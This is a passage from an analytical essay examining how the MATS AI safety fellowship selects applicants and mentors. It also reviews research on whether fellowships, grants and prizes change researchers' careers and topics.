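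One score also has to serve streams that want different people. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, streams that study the inner workings of models strongly favoured mathematics and relevant research, while those working on the control and oversight of AI leaned towards software and soft skills. In streams that test for dangerous capabilities, applicants with higher soft-skill scores did slightly worse. Individual streams differ even more. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation between a stream's own ranking of applicants and the score ranges from 0.88 to −0.60. Most of these rankings cover ten applicants or fewer, so a lot of that spread could be chance.

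MATS also tested some applicants' research judgement by asking them to assess a fictional line of research. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the lowest. The test predicted the streams' choices about as well as the score did, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so the test probably measures something that a CV doesn't show. An obvious weakness is that the 24 people whom MATS caught misusing AI tools averaged the same mark as the honest applicants with the top grade.

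### Whether they turn out to be good fellows

A test can predict which applicants mentors will want without predicting who will do good work, and the coding test is the clearest example. Applicants to MATS's seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took a standard commercial test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that the test predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, but had negligible correlations with mentors' later ratings of the fellows, at −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

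The analysis calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because only people MATS admitted have ratings, and it admitted them partly on their coding. Someone admitted with a poor coding score probably had a compensating strength, such as an excellent paper. Weak coders in the cohort could then do as well as strong ones even though coding ability helps, and the test could still be useful for spotting hopeless applicants.

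This problem, called range restriction, affects nearly every attempt to check a selection process. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports a similar result at an effective altruism fellowship. The organisers faced the same objection and replied that they had accepted most applicants in their two spring cohorts, so the scores of those admitted should have varied more. This makes range restriction a less convincing explanation there, though a student group's fellowship is very different from MATS.

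MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* estimates how well all the application data together, not just coding, could predict a fellow's later rating. It reports the share of variance explained, where 0% is no better than predicting the average rating for everyone and 100% is predicting every fellow's rating exactly. The results for the three cohorts were 8%, 34% and 26%. The summary page gives the maximum as about 25%, which its own figures contradict.

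Even these figures are too high, because each model was fitted to only 55 to 67 fellows, and a model with several inputs will always find some pattern in so few people. The model for the seventh cohort seems to have used five inputs for 57 fellows. Five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variation on average, so a result of 8% is no evidence that the application predicted anything. The models for the other two cohorts had more inputs, including scores from human reviewers, and those applications probably did have some predictive value, though the headline figures overstate it.

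Nobody yet knows whether the language model's scoring does any better, because the summer 2026 fellows had no ratings when the analysis appeared. The closest test used a simplified version, which counted the skills a model judged each past applicant to have at three levels of experience. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, these counts explained 5% and 6% of the variation in ratings, while the human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18%. The MATS analysis rightly calls the comparison unfair to the full scoring system, which does more than count skills. Even so, MATS let a language model remove half of its applicants before anyone had shown that it could match the people it replaced.

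The score has been checked against one outside measure, a five-hour engineering task for applicants to a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the score and the task results of the 87 people who completed it. Range restriction applies here too, since everyone who took the task had already passed several cuts.

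### Why mentors' ratings are a poor yardstick

All of this assumes that mentors' ratings measure how good a fellow is. Mentors grade each fellow on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. If these four grades were unrelated, no single factor could explain much more than a quarter of the variation in them. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that one factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation in every cohort. Strong researchers may well be strong in all four areas, but the more worrying explanation is a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow raises all four grades.

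Mentors also chose the fellows they are grading, so giving a low grade partly means admitting their own mistake. They may grade fellows against others in the same cohort, which would produce the same average however good the cohort is. That could explain why the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. The summary page instead concludes that selection had not improved and that the quality of applicants sets the limit.

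Other measures are inconclusive. MATS has reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.11 to 0.06 over three cohorts, and that the grades had almost no relation to whether the fellow later published. If two measures meant to capture quality barely agree, at least one mostly measures something other than quality.

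An applicant's publication record is the most consistent predictor in the data. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, reviewers' scores for it helped predict both mentors' ratings and later publications. It is unsurprising that people who have published go on to publish more, and this does not help find talented people who have not had the chance to publish.

### References, second attempts and gender

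Applicants could name up to two referees. In the summer 2026 round, 250 applicants named a referee at an AI safety organisation, and streams ranked 19.6% of them, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. This was by far the largest gap for any type of referee in MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Streams ranked 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI, compared with 9.2% of those without such a referee.

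These references are much less useful for predicting how a fellow will perform. In the ninth cohort, fellows who had one received ratings 0.33 points higher on average, but MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* shows that the reference explained nothing further after accounting for reviewers' scores. The summary page still recommends pointing these references out to the streams, which seems a mistake. Doing so would further favor people who already know someone in the field, on top of the relevance discount, with no sign that it would improve selection.

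About a quarter of applicants had applied before, and streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Among those who reached the streams, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%, even though the two groups had nearly the same average score. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* attributes most of the overall difference to the early stages and describes the gap as much narrower among those who reached the streams. The ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.8, but the gap in percentage points grew from 9 to 11. Mentors evidently liked something about returning applicants that the score didn't measure. Returning applicants may have learned a good deal since their first attempt, or perhaps only those who came close the first time applied again.

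The differences by gender are smaller. In summer 2026, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women won an offer or a place on the waiting list, a gap that chance could easily explain. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four cohorts, and women did better than men in two and worse in two. Across all four, the rates were 8.2% for men and 7.8% for women. There were too few non-binary applicants, and too few applicants from most racial groups, to draw useful conclusions.

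These figures are incomplete, because MATS had a recorded gender for only 107 of the 189 successful applicants in summer 2026. Similar success rates also don't prove that the process is fair, since one group may have had stronger applicants. Women's share of applicants with a recorded gender rose from 24% in the seventh cohort to 31% in the tenth, but men still outnumbered them about two to one before selection began.

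### Watching people work

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, selects fellows differently. Applicants to Nanda's stream do a research task that takes 12 hours or more. The aim is to find the best applicants and not just those who look good on paper, though the method is still very noisy, according to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)*. The top 32 or so for summer 2026 then spent five weeks in an online trial, and only some continued to the full programme, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

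Of Nanda's trainees, 23 also went through the general process, where nine scored above the cutoff and 14 below it. Streams ranked five of the nine and eight of the 14, so trainees in the two groups were about equally likely to be ranked. The MATS analysis notes that most of the eight came through Nanda's separate process. It concludes that the score had correctly identified the 14 as below the bar. That conclusion assumes the bar was in the right place, yet a mentor who had watched the 14 work for weeks wanted more than half of them.

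The numbers are tiny, and Nanda could be wrong about them. Trials also take a lot of applicants' time. An engineer with a job and children may manage a 12-hour task over a few weekends but not a five-week programme. Trials can therefore disadvantage people with little free time, even though they are fairer to those without an impressive record.

### Who chooses the mentors

Fellows can only choose among the mentors MATS has accepted, and places for mentors have become competitive too. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take about 80.

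MATS asked 12 advisers from safety non-profits, company safety teams, policy institutes and funders to rate the candidate mentors, with about four advisers typically rating each one. It generally accepted candidates who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers help choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows.

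The method has since become more formal. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), a job advertisement, describes a selection committee as well as advisers. The person hired will also consider how earlier fellows rated returning mentors and what became of those fellows, then propose how many places each mentor and line of research should get. MATS's leadership makes the final decision.

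One argument for the chain is that no small staff can judge every branch of AI safety research, while people who work in a subject usually know who is good at it and who neglects their students. Advisers may also be more candid in private, because the field is small and they will meet the people they criticise again.

Outsiders cannot check any of this. MATS at first published only summary facts about its advisers, such as how many worked in each subfield. One critic objected that readers could learn almost nothing from such facts about whether to trust the judgements, and that publishing names would at least make somebody accountable. MATS later named some of the advisers but kept their ratings private. That is a sensible compromise, because readers now know some of the people whose judgement they are relying on, and the advisers' opinions of their colleagues stay confidential.

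The advisers' mistakes affect every later stage of selection. If they undervalue a subject, it gets few mentors, and even talented applicants can't choose it. In the winter 2024–25 round, MATS accepted a smaller share of the interpretability researchers who applied than of those working on evaluations and oversight. The interpretability applicants may have been weaker that year, or the advisers may have grown tired of the subject. Taking some mentors with middling ratings is a useful safeguard against the advisers' mistakes, and MATS could strengthen it by reserving a few places for mentors the advisers disagree about.

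### Improving the odds on both sides

An organiser could test a score like this one with little extra work. MATS could add 50 applicants from just below the cut to the pool that the streams review, with all scores hidden. That would add about 6% to the streams' reading. If mentors wanted these applicants nearly as often as those just above the cut, the cut would be arbitrary, and a lottery among applicants near it would do as well. To learn whether the score predicts good research, MATS would also have to admit a few of the applicants from below the cut and have researchers who did not choose the fellows grade everyone's finished work with the names removed.

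The program could drop the relevance discount immediately, at least at the stage where the discount can prevent a mentor from seeing an application. It could leave references until the streams have made a shortlist.

MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that software flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of the applicants it checked. Applicants whose answer to one widely answered question was flagged succeeded about half as often as the rest. The analysis called for a clearer policy. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now forbid applicants to use language models for any part of the application unless a form or test allows it, though it is unclear whether the analysis led to this change. Since detectors make mistakes, particularly with people who use language models to correct their English, MATS should let applicants respond to an accusation before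 it disqualifies them.

For winter 2027, MATS planned a new coding test of three to five hours for some empirical applicants, along with a 20-minute reasoning test for everyone. The old results came from a different coding test, so they can't show that the new one is useless, but three to five hours is a lot to ask of applicants without evidence that the test is useful.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who won a place in OpenAI's stream for autumn 2026, estimates that a typical applicant needs about 18 hours before any interview. If the 678 people who reached the streams in summer without getting an offer each spent that long, they spent about 12,200 hours in total, or roughly six years of full-time work. Some of them will have learned something from applying, but an organiser could save much of the remaining time by asking for long essays only from people a stream already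 wants to consider.

The same account is encouraging for applicants. Its author had no machine learning experience on their CV, scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test and was turned down by eight of the nine streams they applied to. But they did have three mathematics and planning papers and an internship at a large technology company. They believe a detailed research proposal won them the interview, and they wish they had written fewer, better proposals, for perhaps three to five streams.

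One success can't show which part of an application mattered, but the advice fits the wider figures. Streams select for such different things that a rejection from one is weak evidence about the next, and an outsider who picks streams near their existing expertise faces a smaller discount. Applications predict performance poorly, so a rejection from MATS as a whole isn't very informative either. MATS doesn't count earlier attempts against applicants and routinely accepts people who have applied several times.

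## Measuring what a fellowship does for a career

Because of the selection effect, a fellowship can't measure what it did for its alumni without knowing what happened to similar applicants it rejected. Most programmes publish figures only about the people they accepted, and those figures also need checking.

### What programmes report

In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. A few months earlier, MATS had given the same percentages only for alumni who graduated before 2025, and had counted only start-ups that were still active.

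Leaving out recent graduates makes the figure more informative. In the cohort before that earlier appeal, 75 of the 98 fellows were staying on for an extension. Fellows on an extension are working on AI safety, but MATS is still paying them, so their work there is weak evidence about their careers. Ten percent of 446 fellows is about 45 founders, and the number of start-ups must be smaller if some of them founded one together.

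Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, that over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time. In an earlier job advertisement, for its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer.

The two sets of figures don't necessarily show a decline. If 42% of fellows got offers and 85% of those accepted, 36% would have joined, which fits both statements about hiring. Some of the 200 may also have finished too recently to have published. And the early percentages covered few people, since Anthropic planned its six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, of whom 40% would be four to six people.

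The hiring rate also doesn't measure how much difference the fellowship made, since Anthropic might have hired some of these fellows anyway and others might have found a safety job elsewhere.

### Alumni who don't answer

A survey percentage also depends on who replies. In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023, what they were doing. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, so it must have asked about 157 people. Of those who replied, 56 (78%) were doing alignment research.

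The survey can't tell us about the other 85, but we can work out the limits. If none of them did such work, the true share was:

56 ÷ 157 = 36%

If all of them did, it was:

(56 + 85) ÷ 157 = 90%

Neither extreme is likely. If half of the alumni who didn't respond were doing alignment research, the overall share would be 63%. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a questionnaire about it, so the true figure was probably below 78%, though busy researchers at frontier labs might not have responded either.

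The 78% also combines two quite different groups, the roughly 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment and the 29% who were doing research independently. An independent researcher might have a generous grant or be living on savings between job applications. The share of all alumni with a job or internship in alignment could be anywhere from 22% to 76%.

MATS said at the time that it was separately looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. This method is better because it doesn't depend on who replies, but someone must still decide how to classify each job. Three alumni told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). One described being on Anthropic's pretraining team, one doing "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third working with start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Someone reading only job titles could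 easily classify these jobs differently.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. In the analyses of its selection process, MATS breaks down 106 of them by the respondent's most recent cohort. The table below combines some cohorts because several had very few respondents. MATS counted blank answers as "no".

| Most recent cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Paper at a top conference | Received funding since MATS |
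|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth or fifth | 20 | 85% | 50% | 90% |
| Sixth | 23 | 74% | 43% | 65% |
| Seventh | 30 | 73% | 30% | 30% |
| Eighth | 33 | 36% | 18% | 21% |

The eighth MATS cohort took place in summer 2025, and its members had barely finished when they were surveyed, so the falling percentages don't mean that MATS got worse.

The employment figures from this survey are unusable. They list 101 of the 106 respondents at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 people appear in both groups. The overlap may come from counting the labs as safety organisations, but a frontier-lab share of 81% is hard to believe when so many alumni are at non-profits, government institutes and universities. The written summary gives the share at safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, but no cohort in the table is below 83%.

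The survey's publication figures look more reliable, because MATS also keeps a record of fellows' papers that doesn't depend on replies. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 76% and 77% of fellows in the sixth and seventh cohorts had at least one paper on record, close to the survey's 74% and 73%. But the survey looks less reliable for the fifth cohort, in which all ten respondents had published, compared with 65% of the fellows on record.

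### What alumni credit

The 2025 survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. They most often cited better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21) and one-to-one support from MATS staff (13).

Unlike the table, the written summary puts connections and the CV first and has alumni naming skills less often. The writer may have added together mentions of the CV, connections and references, which total 75, but an alumnus who named all three would be counted three times. The earlier survey is consistent with the table. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them get through hiring rounds, 49% said it had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise.

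The distinction matters to a funder because the field gains a better researcher if Mara learns to run experiments properly. If her CV gets her a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have had, only she benefits.

In the 2024 survey, MATS also asked alumni to judge what would have happened without it. Among respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. Combining the two answers makes the result hard to interpret, because someone who thinks there was a 20% chance they would not have published can honestly answer "possibly". Others thought MATS had only sped up their work, 14% by one to six months and 10% by more than six months.

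Even candid alumni can't know how their careers would have gone if MATS had rejected them. Still, their answers contain information that a count of jobs doesn't. For example, 30% said they would have taken part with no stipend at all, so the money probably changed little for them. But the survey couldn't reach people who turned down a place or never applied because they couldn't afford to take part, so it doesn't show that MATS could stop paying stipends.

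Some alumni reported downsides. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job. Another had annoyed their doctoral supervisor by taking time away to do unrelated work. A third left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, which slowed their involvement, though they wondered whether this was useful to learn. A list of successful alumni leaves out these downsides, and people with bad experiences may be less likely to answer a survey.

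### Who was going to publish anyway

MATS tried to predict from fellows' applications which of them would later publish. For the four cohorts with enough data, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the eighth and ninth cohorts, the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publication record was a stronger predictor than any other information, including coding test results, education and level of experience.

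These AUCs are too high because each model was tested on the same fellows it was fitted to, and the eighth cohort had only 21; the analysis includes this caveat. The finding that past publications matter is more credible because it appeared in two cohorts.

MATS also selects for research records, so a high publication rate among its alumni proves little about the program's effect. Comparing fellows who stayed for an extension with those who didn't raises the same problem. From the fifth to the eighth cohort, 75% of fellows who seem to have stayed had published, compared with 59% of the rest. The extra months surely helped some of them, but fellows with promising projects also had more reason to stay.

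Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, argues that many rejected applicants are very capable and can't find anything better. In Kidd's view, a junior researcher without MATS would realistically apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. That may be true of many rejected applicants, but they can now apply to several other fellowships. Kidd also says that an independent analysis would be preferable to an internal one. Settling the matter would require finding the rejected applicants and seeing what they did.

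### People who just missed

Award winners were already stronger on average than losers, so comparing all winners with all losers would be unfair. A *near-miss comparison* uses only people who scored just above or just below the cutoff. If the judges' scores are slightly noisy, which of these people won is largely luck, and later differences between the two groups are probably due to the award.

The Dutch national research funder offers unusually good conditions for such a study. It gives early-career grants of €250,000 to people who have recently finished a doctorate, and it funds strictly in order of score. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers:

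| What happened later | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants who had narrowly won the grant had received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who had narrowly missed it. Applicants with neighbouring ranks on the same side of the cutoff showed no such difference, which is good evidence that the first grant caused the gap.

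Near misses reduced their chances of winning a mid-career grant by applying less often than narrow winners. Among those who applied, about 25% of near misses and 44% of narrow winners succeeded. If near misses had applied as often as narrow winners and kept their success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing roughly a third of the gap between the two groups. This estimate is rough because those who didn't apply might have had worse chances than those who did.

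The grant doesn't seem to have made the winners better researchers. Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff. Reviewers of the second grant may have been impressed by the first, or the winners may have had more time to write a good proposal. Either way, the award changed careers far more than it changed measured research output. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, reports a similar overall pattern. Winners had more research income afterwards but showed no other overall difference in academic output, although women who won gained more citations and influence than women who lost.

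The Dutch gap may be larger than a typical funder would find. The same small group of programmes dominates funding for young Dutch scientists, so losing probably matters more there than in a country with many alternatives.

Rejection might even help some people. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares junior scientists who narrowly won grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with those who narrowly missed them. It reports that the near misses later outperformed the winners, even though they received an average of $0.29 million less from the NIH in the first five years. The difference in NIH funding disappeared in the next five years.

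The near misses may have done better because failure pushed them to improve, or because the weaker ones gave up, leaving a stronger group than the winners. If 100 near misses and 100 winners are equally good on average, and the weakest 20 near misses leave research, the average of the other 80 goes up although nobody has improved. Wang, Jones and Wang tried to correct for this by removing the weakest winners as well, but that works only if the same sort of people would have dropped out of both groups. The result shouldn't reassure funders, because it gives no evidence that the people who left did well.

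### Evidence from American fellowships

These studies concern grants to people who already run their own research. American doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships are more like the programmes that AI safety funders run, though the fellowships last much longer.

The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship pays for three years of doctoral study, worth $138,000 in 2021. The foundation also publishes the names of applicants who earned an honorable mention but no money. Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, compared 3,678 winners and honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005. They didn't have the judges' scores, so they matched people on factors including year, field, gender, type of university and whether they had already published.

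Winning the fellowship raised the chance of finishing the doctorate by 2.5 percentage points, of taking a postdoctoral position by 5.7 points and of taking an academic research job by 4.3 points. It had no detectable effect on getting a tenure-track post straight afterwards. Winners also published more, were cited more and had more co-authors. These effects are modest, partly because about 85% of the sample finished their doctorates. Applicants who received honourable mentions also got some public recognition and usually found paid work as teaching or research assistants, so the study doesn't compare winners with people who had no support.

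*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) estimated that winning an NIH postdoctoral fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, a 20% increase. For the NIH's standard research grants, the increase was only 7%. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, also by Jacob and Lefgren, suggests that the effects may be small because researchers who fail to win one grant find money elsewhere.

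Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, dispute part of Jacob and Lefgren's method, which used the line between funded and unfunded scores. NIH staff consider their institute's priorities and the quality of the training on offer as well as the scores. Heggeness and colleagues found that about one application in eight got a decision that didn't match its score. If staff pick the more promising of two applicants with similar scores, luck alone doesn't separate the winners from the losers near the line.

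One study of 14,276 fellowship applicants matched winners with similar losers. Before matching, 26.6% of winners and 16.5% of losers later received an NIH research grant, a gap of 10.1 percentage points. After matching, the estimated effect of the fellowship was 4.0 to 6.3 points. For the NIH's most prestigious type of grant, the gap before matching was 8.2 points and the estimated effect was 2.6 to 4.6 points.

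About half of the apparent benefit was a selection effect, even among applicants who had all scored fairly well. Some of the rest may be too, because matching can't account for strengths that staff noticed but didn't record.

### What carries over to twelve weeks

The percentages themselves don't apply to a programme like MATS. Three years of funding could easily do more for somebody than a 12-week programme. But a short fellowship gives people a mentor and an introduction to a field where they may know nobody, whereas a Dutch grant winner already has a doctorate and a profession. MATS could have a larger effect on a physicist who has never met a safety researcher than any of the effects reported above.

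A prestigious grant helps in academia partly because committees there look for one, but a frontier lab can test a candidate's coding and read their work, so it may care less about which fellowship they held.

The finding about persistence seems more likely to carry over. Someone who narrowly misses a fellowship may conclude that they aren't good enough and take a job in another industry. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost MATS almost nothing. These applicants have good reason to try again if they came close, because streams ranked returning applicants more often than first-timers.

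Timing could also matter more in AI safety than in biology. If a fellowship gets someone into a safety job six months sooner, a study that only checks five years later will find no effect. A funder who expects the most important decisions about AI to come soon might value those six months a great deal.

### A study a fellowship could run

MATS already has most of what it needs for a near-miss comparison. For summer 2026, it made roughly 120 offers and kept about 63 other ranked applicants on a waiting list. For each stream, the study would compare the lowest-ranked applicants who got an offer with the highest-ranked applicants who did not.

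MATS should save the rankings before it makes any offers and record every departure from them. Otherwise the study would have the problem that Heggeness and colleagues found at the NIH. A small lottery would be a better design. Each stream could name two applicants it would be equally happy to take for its last place, and MATS could toss a coin to decide who gets the offer, so mentors would lose very little.

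The main outcome might be whether someone spends at least half their working week on paid AI safety research two years after the programme starts, when even a 12-month extension would be over. The definition should exclude work funded by MATS itself, and evaluators should decide in advance how to classify difficult cases, such as a job on a lab's pretraining team. Two people who don't know who received an offer could classify everyone from public profiles and a short questionnaire. Additional checks at one and three years would help distinguish a fellowship that changes careers from one that only speeds them up.

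The organisers should also record how many safety jobs each person applied for, since discouragement may explain part of any gap in outcomes. Reviewers could grade each person's best piece of work with the name removed. But the study needs one main outcome, chosen and published beforehand, because someone who checks ten outcomes will probably find one that makes the programme look good.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. The table assumes that 70% of those with offers end up in safety research and that each cohort supplies 40 people on each side of the line. It uses the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists.

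| Share of near misses in safety research | Difference to detect | People needed on each side | Cohorts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 93 | 3 |
| 60% | 10 points | 356 | 9 |
| 65% | 5 points | 1,376 | 35 |

At three cohorts a year, MATS could recruit enough people to detect a 20-point effect in one year and a 10-point effect in three. Recruiting enough to detect an effect as small as those in the American studies would take almost 12 years, unless MATS pooled its applicants with those of other fellowships. If a one-year study found no clear difference, the effect would probably not be much above 20 points, but MATS could still have a smaller one.

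Some near misses will get in when others decline their offers, or will succeed on a second attempt. The analysis should keep them in their original group, because those who get in later may be the most determined, but this makes the effect harder to detect. If a quarter of the near misses eventually became fellows and benefited as much as the others, a 20-point effect would show up as a 15-point gap, and the study would need 162 people in each group instead of 93.

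Rejected applicants also need a reason to reply. MATS could use its application form to ask for permission to follow up, and pay $50 for each completed questionnaire. If all 712 people needed to detect a 10-point effect replied, one round would cost $35,600, about a third more than the $27,000 in stipend and computing that MATS offered each summer 2026 fellow. An outside team should do the analysis, as Kidd's remark about independent evaluation implies.

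The result would apply only to applicants near the selection cutoff. It would help a funder decide whether to pay for 20 more places, but the strongest fellows might gain more than those near the cutoff, or might have succeeded without any help.

A near-miss comparison can also exaggerate the benefit to the field. Suppose a lab has one vacancy, and the fellowship lets Mara beat a near miss who would otherwise have got the job. Evaluators would count one more success among the fellows and one fewer among the near misses, but the lab would still have only one new researcher. To find out how often this happens, they could ask employers who hired fellows whether they had another candidate they would have been happy to hire.

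## Testing whether rewards move researchers to new topics

Mara's fellowship may have moved her from working on images to monitoring AI agents, even if somebody equally good would otherwise have filled her job. The best evidence on whether rewards change researchers' topics comes from other sciences, mainly medicine and mathematics, which have decades of prizes and grants to study.

### Whether topics grow after a prize

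Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, tested whether a topic grows faster after somebody who works on it wins a prize. They gathered 405 prizes from Wikipedia, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to every topic that the winner had started on before the prize and had published at least ten papers on. This gave 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines, or about four per award, so many may not be what the jury meant to honour.

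Prizewinning topics are often doing well before the prize, so Jin and colleagues corrected for this selection effect by *matching*. For each prizewinning topic, they found up to 40 similar topics in the same discipline that had not won a prize. They then picked five so that the prizewinning and matched groups had statistically indistinguishable records in each of the ten years before the prize, on six measures that included papers, citations and newcomers.

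They then compared how much the two groups changed after the prize, a method economists call "difference in differences". Suppose that a topic and its five matches each produce 100 papers in the year of the prize. Ten years later, the prizewinning topic produces 280 and the matches average 200. The prizewinning topic has gained 180 papers a year, but 100 of these would probably have appeared anyway, since the matches gained 100 on average. The remaining 80 put its output 40% above that of the matches. This correction matters because the matched topics in the actual study published roughly 80% more papers a year after the prize date than before it.

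The average gaps ten years after the prize were large:

| Measure | Prizewinning topics compared with matches |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% more |
| Scientists who kept publishing on the topic | 55% more |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% more |
| Star scientists (the most cited 5% of the discipline) | 47% more |

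After five years, the gaps were between 17% and 30%. Nearly half of the newcomers were just starting their publishing careers. Physics Magazine gives an example of how a prize might attract them. After the astrophysicist Nissanke won a $100,000 early-career prize in 2020, more students and postdocs showed interest in joining her group.

Topics varied a lot around these averages. Only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew the topics they were matched with, and about half would presumably have done so if prizes made no difference.

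Extra grant money doesn't seem to explain the growth. For 2,853 topics with NIH funding, Jin and colleagues found that prizewinning topics had received no more NIH money than their matches before the prize, and that the amount stayed flat afterwards. They had no data on funding from charities, companies or other governments.

Prize money also mattered little. Prizes with money predicted only 1.9% more growth in citations than prizes without, while prizes confined to one discipline predicted 5.3% more than broader prizes. The strongest predictor was how recently the winner had taken up the topic. Starting one standard deviation more recently was associated with 14.6% more growth. If these relationships are causal, a funder would do better to honour recent work in a single discipline than to add money to a general award.

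They may well not be causal, because juries could be picking topics that are about to grow. Imagine two topics with identical records up to 2006. The jurors have heard at conferences that one has just produced a method that dozens of laboratories plan to adopt. They honour its inventor, and the topic then grows quickly. Matching can't correct for this, because what the jurors know isn't yet reflected in the number of papers. The finding about recent work fits this explanation equally well, since a new topic usually has more growth ahead of it. Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as non-causal.

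Newer research makes the jury explanation more plausible. *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners* (Tian et al., 2025) compared prizewinners with contenders whose work had similar impact. The winners were more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways, and their work was more novel both before and after the prize, according to Kellogg Insight's *Yifang Ma*. If juries respond to qualities in people that citation counts miss, they may do the same with topics. Jin, Ma and Uzzi all worked on this later study, so it extends their earlier research but does not independently check it.

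The comparison can also double count researchers who move between topics. Suppose that 100 people work on each of two topics and a prize draws ten of them from one to the other. The prizewinning topic is now 22% larger than the other (110 to 90), though it grew by only 10% and the discipline did not grow at all. Using five matches for each topic reduces this problem. But a safety funder should still care where newcomers come from, because they add to safety research only if they come from outside it, for example from image recognition.

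### The winner's neighbours

A prize could also draw attention away from other researchers who work on topics close to the winner's. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart studied this using 393 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) had appointed as investigators. The appointment brings years of funding and is about the most prestigious honour an American biologist can get in mid-career.

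Reschke and colleagues took 1,950 papers that these scientists had published in the two years before their appointments. For each, they used an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find an average of 27 older papers on closely related subjects. They paired each related paper with a random paper on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue. All of these papers existed before the appointments, so the appointments cannot have changed their quality.

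After the appointment, the neighbouring papers received about 7% fewer citations a year than expected from the comparison papers, and they never recovered. The loss was greatest for the newest papers and for those closest to the winner's subject. There was no loss for papers that were at least seven years old at the time.

Reschke and colleagues suggest that the neighbours lost citations because other researchers moved away from the topic. Most of the loss came from papers on very similar subjects, and the papers that still cited the neighbours tended to be on slightly more distant ones. The missing citations don't seem to have simply gone to the winners, since Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew*, found that an HHMI appointment gave the winner's earlier papers only a small, short-lived boost.

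This evidence is stronger than the evidence on growing topics because Reschke and colleagues tested several rival explanations, such as the possibility that the winners' fields had already peaked. The loss remained when they used comparison papers from fields of similar size or maturity, and when they used the neighbours of equally cited scientists whom HHMI had not appointed. Neighbouring papers by the winner's past collaborators showed no loss, but those by future collaborators did. We would expect this if the appointment caused the loss, since nobody could yet know about a future collaboration. Juries might still tend to honour people just as they finish a problem, which none of these checks would detect.

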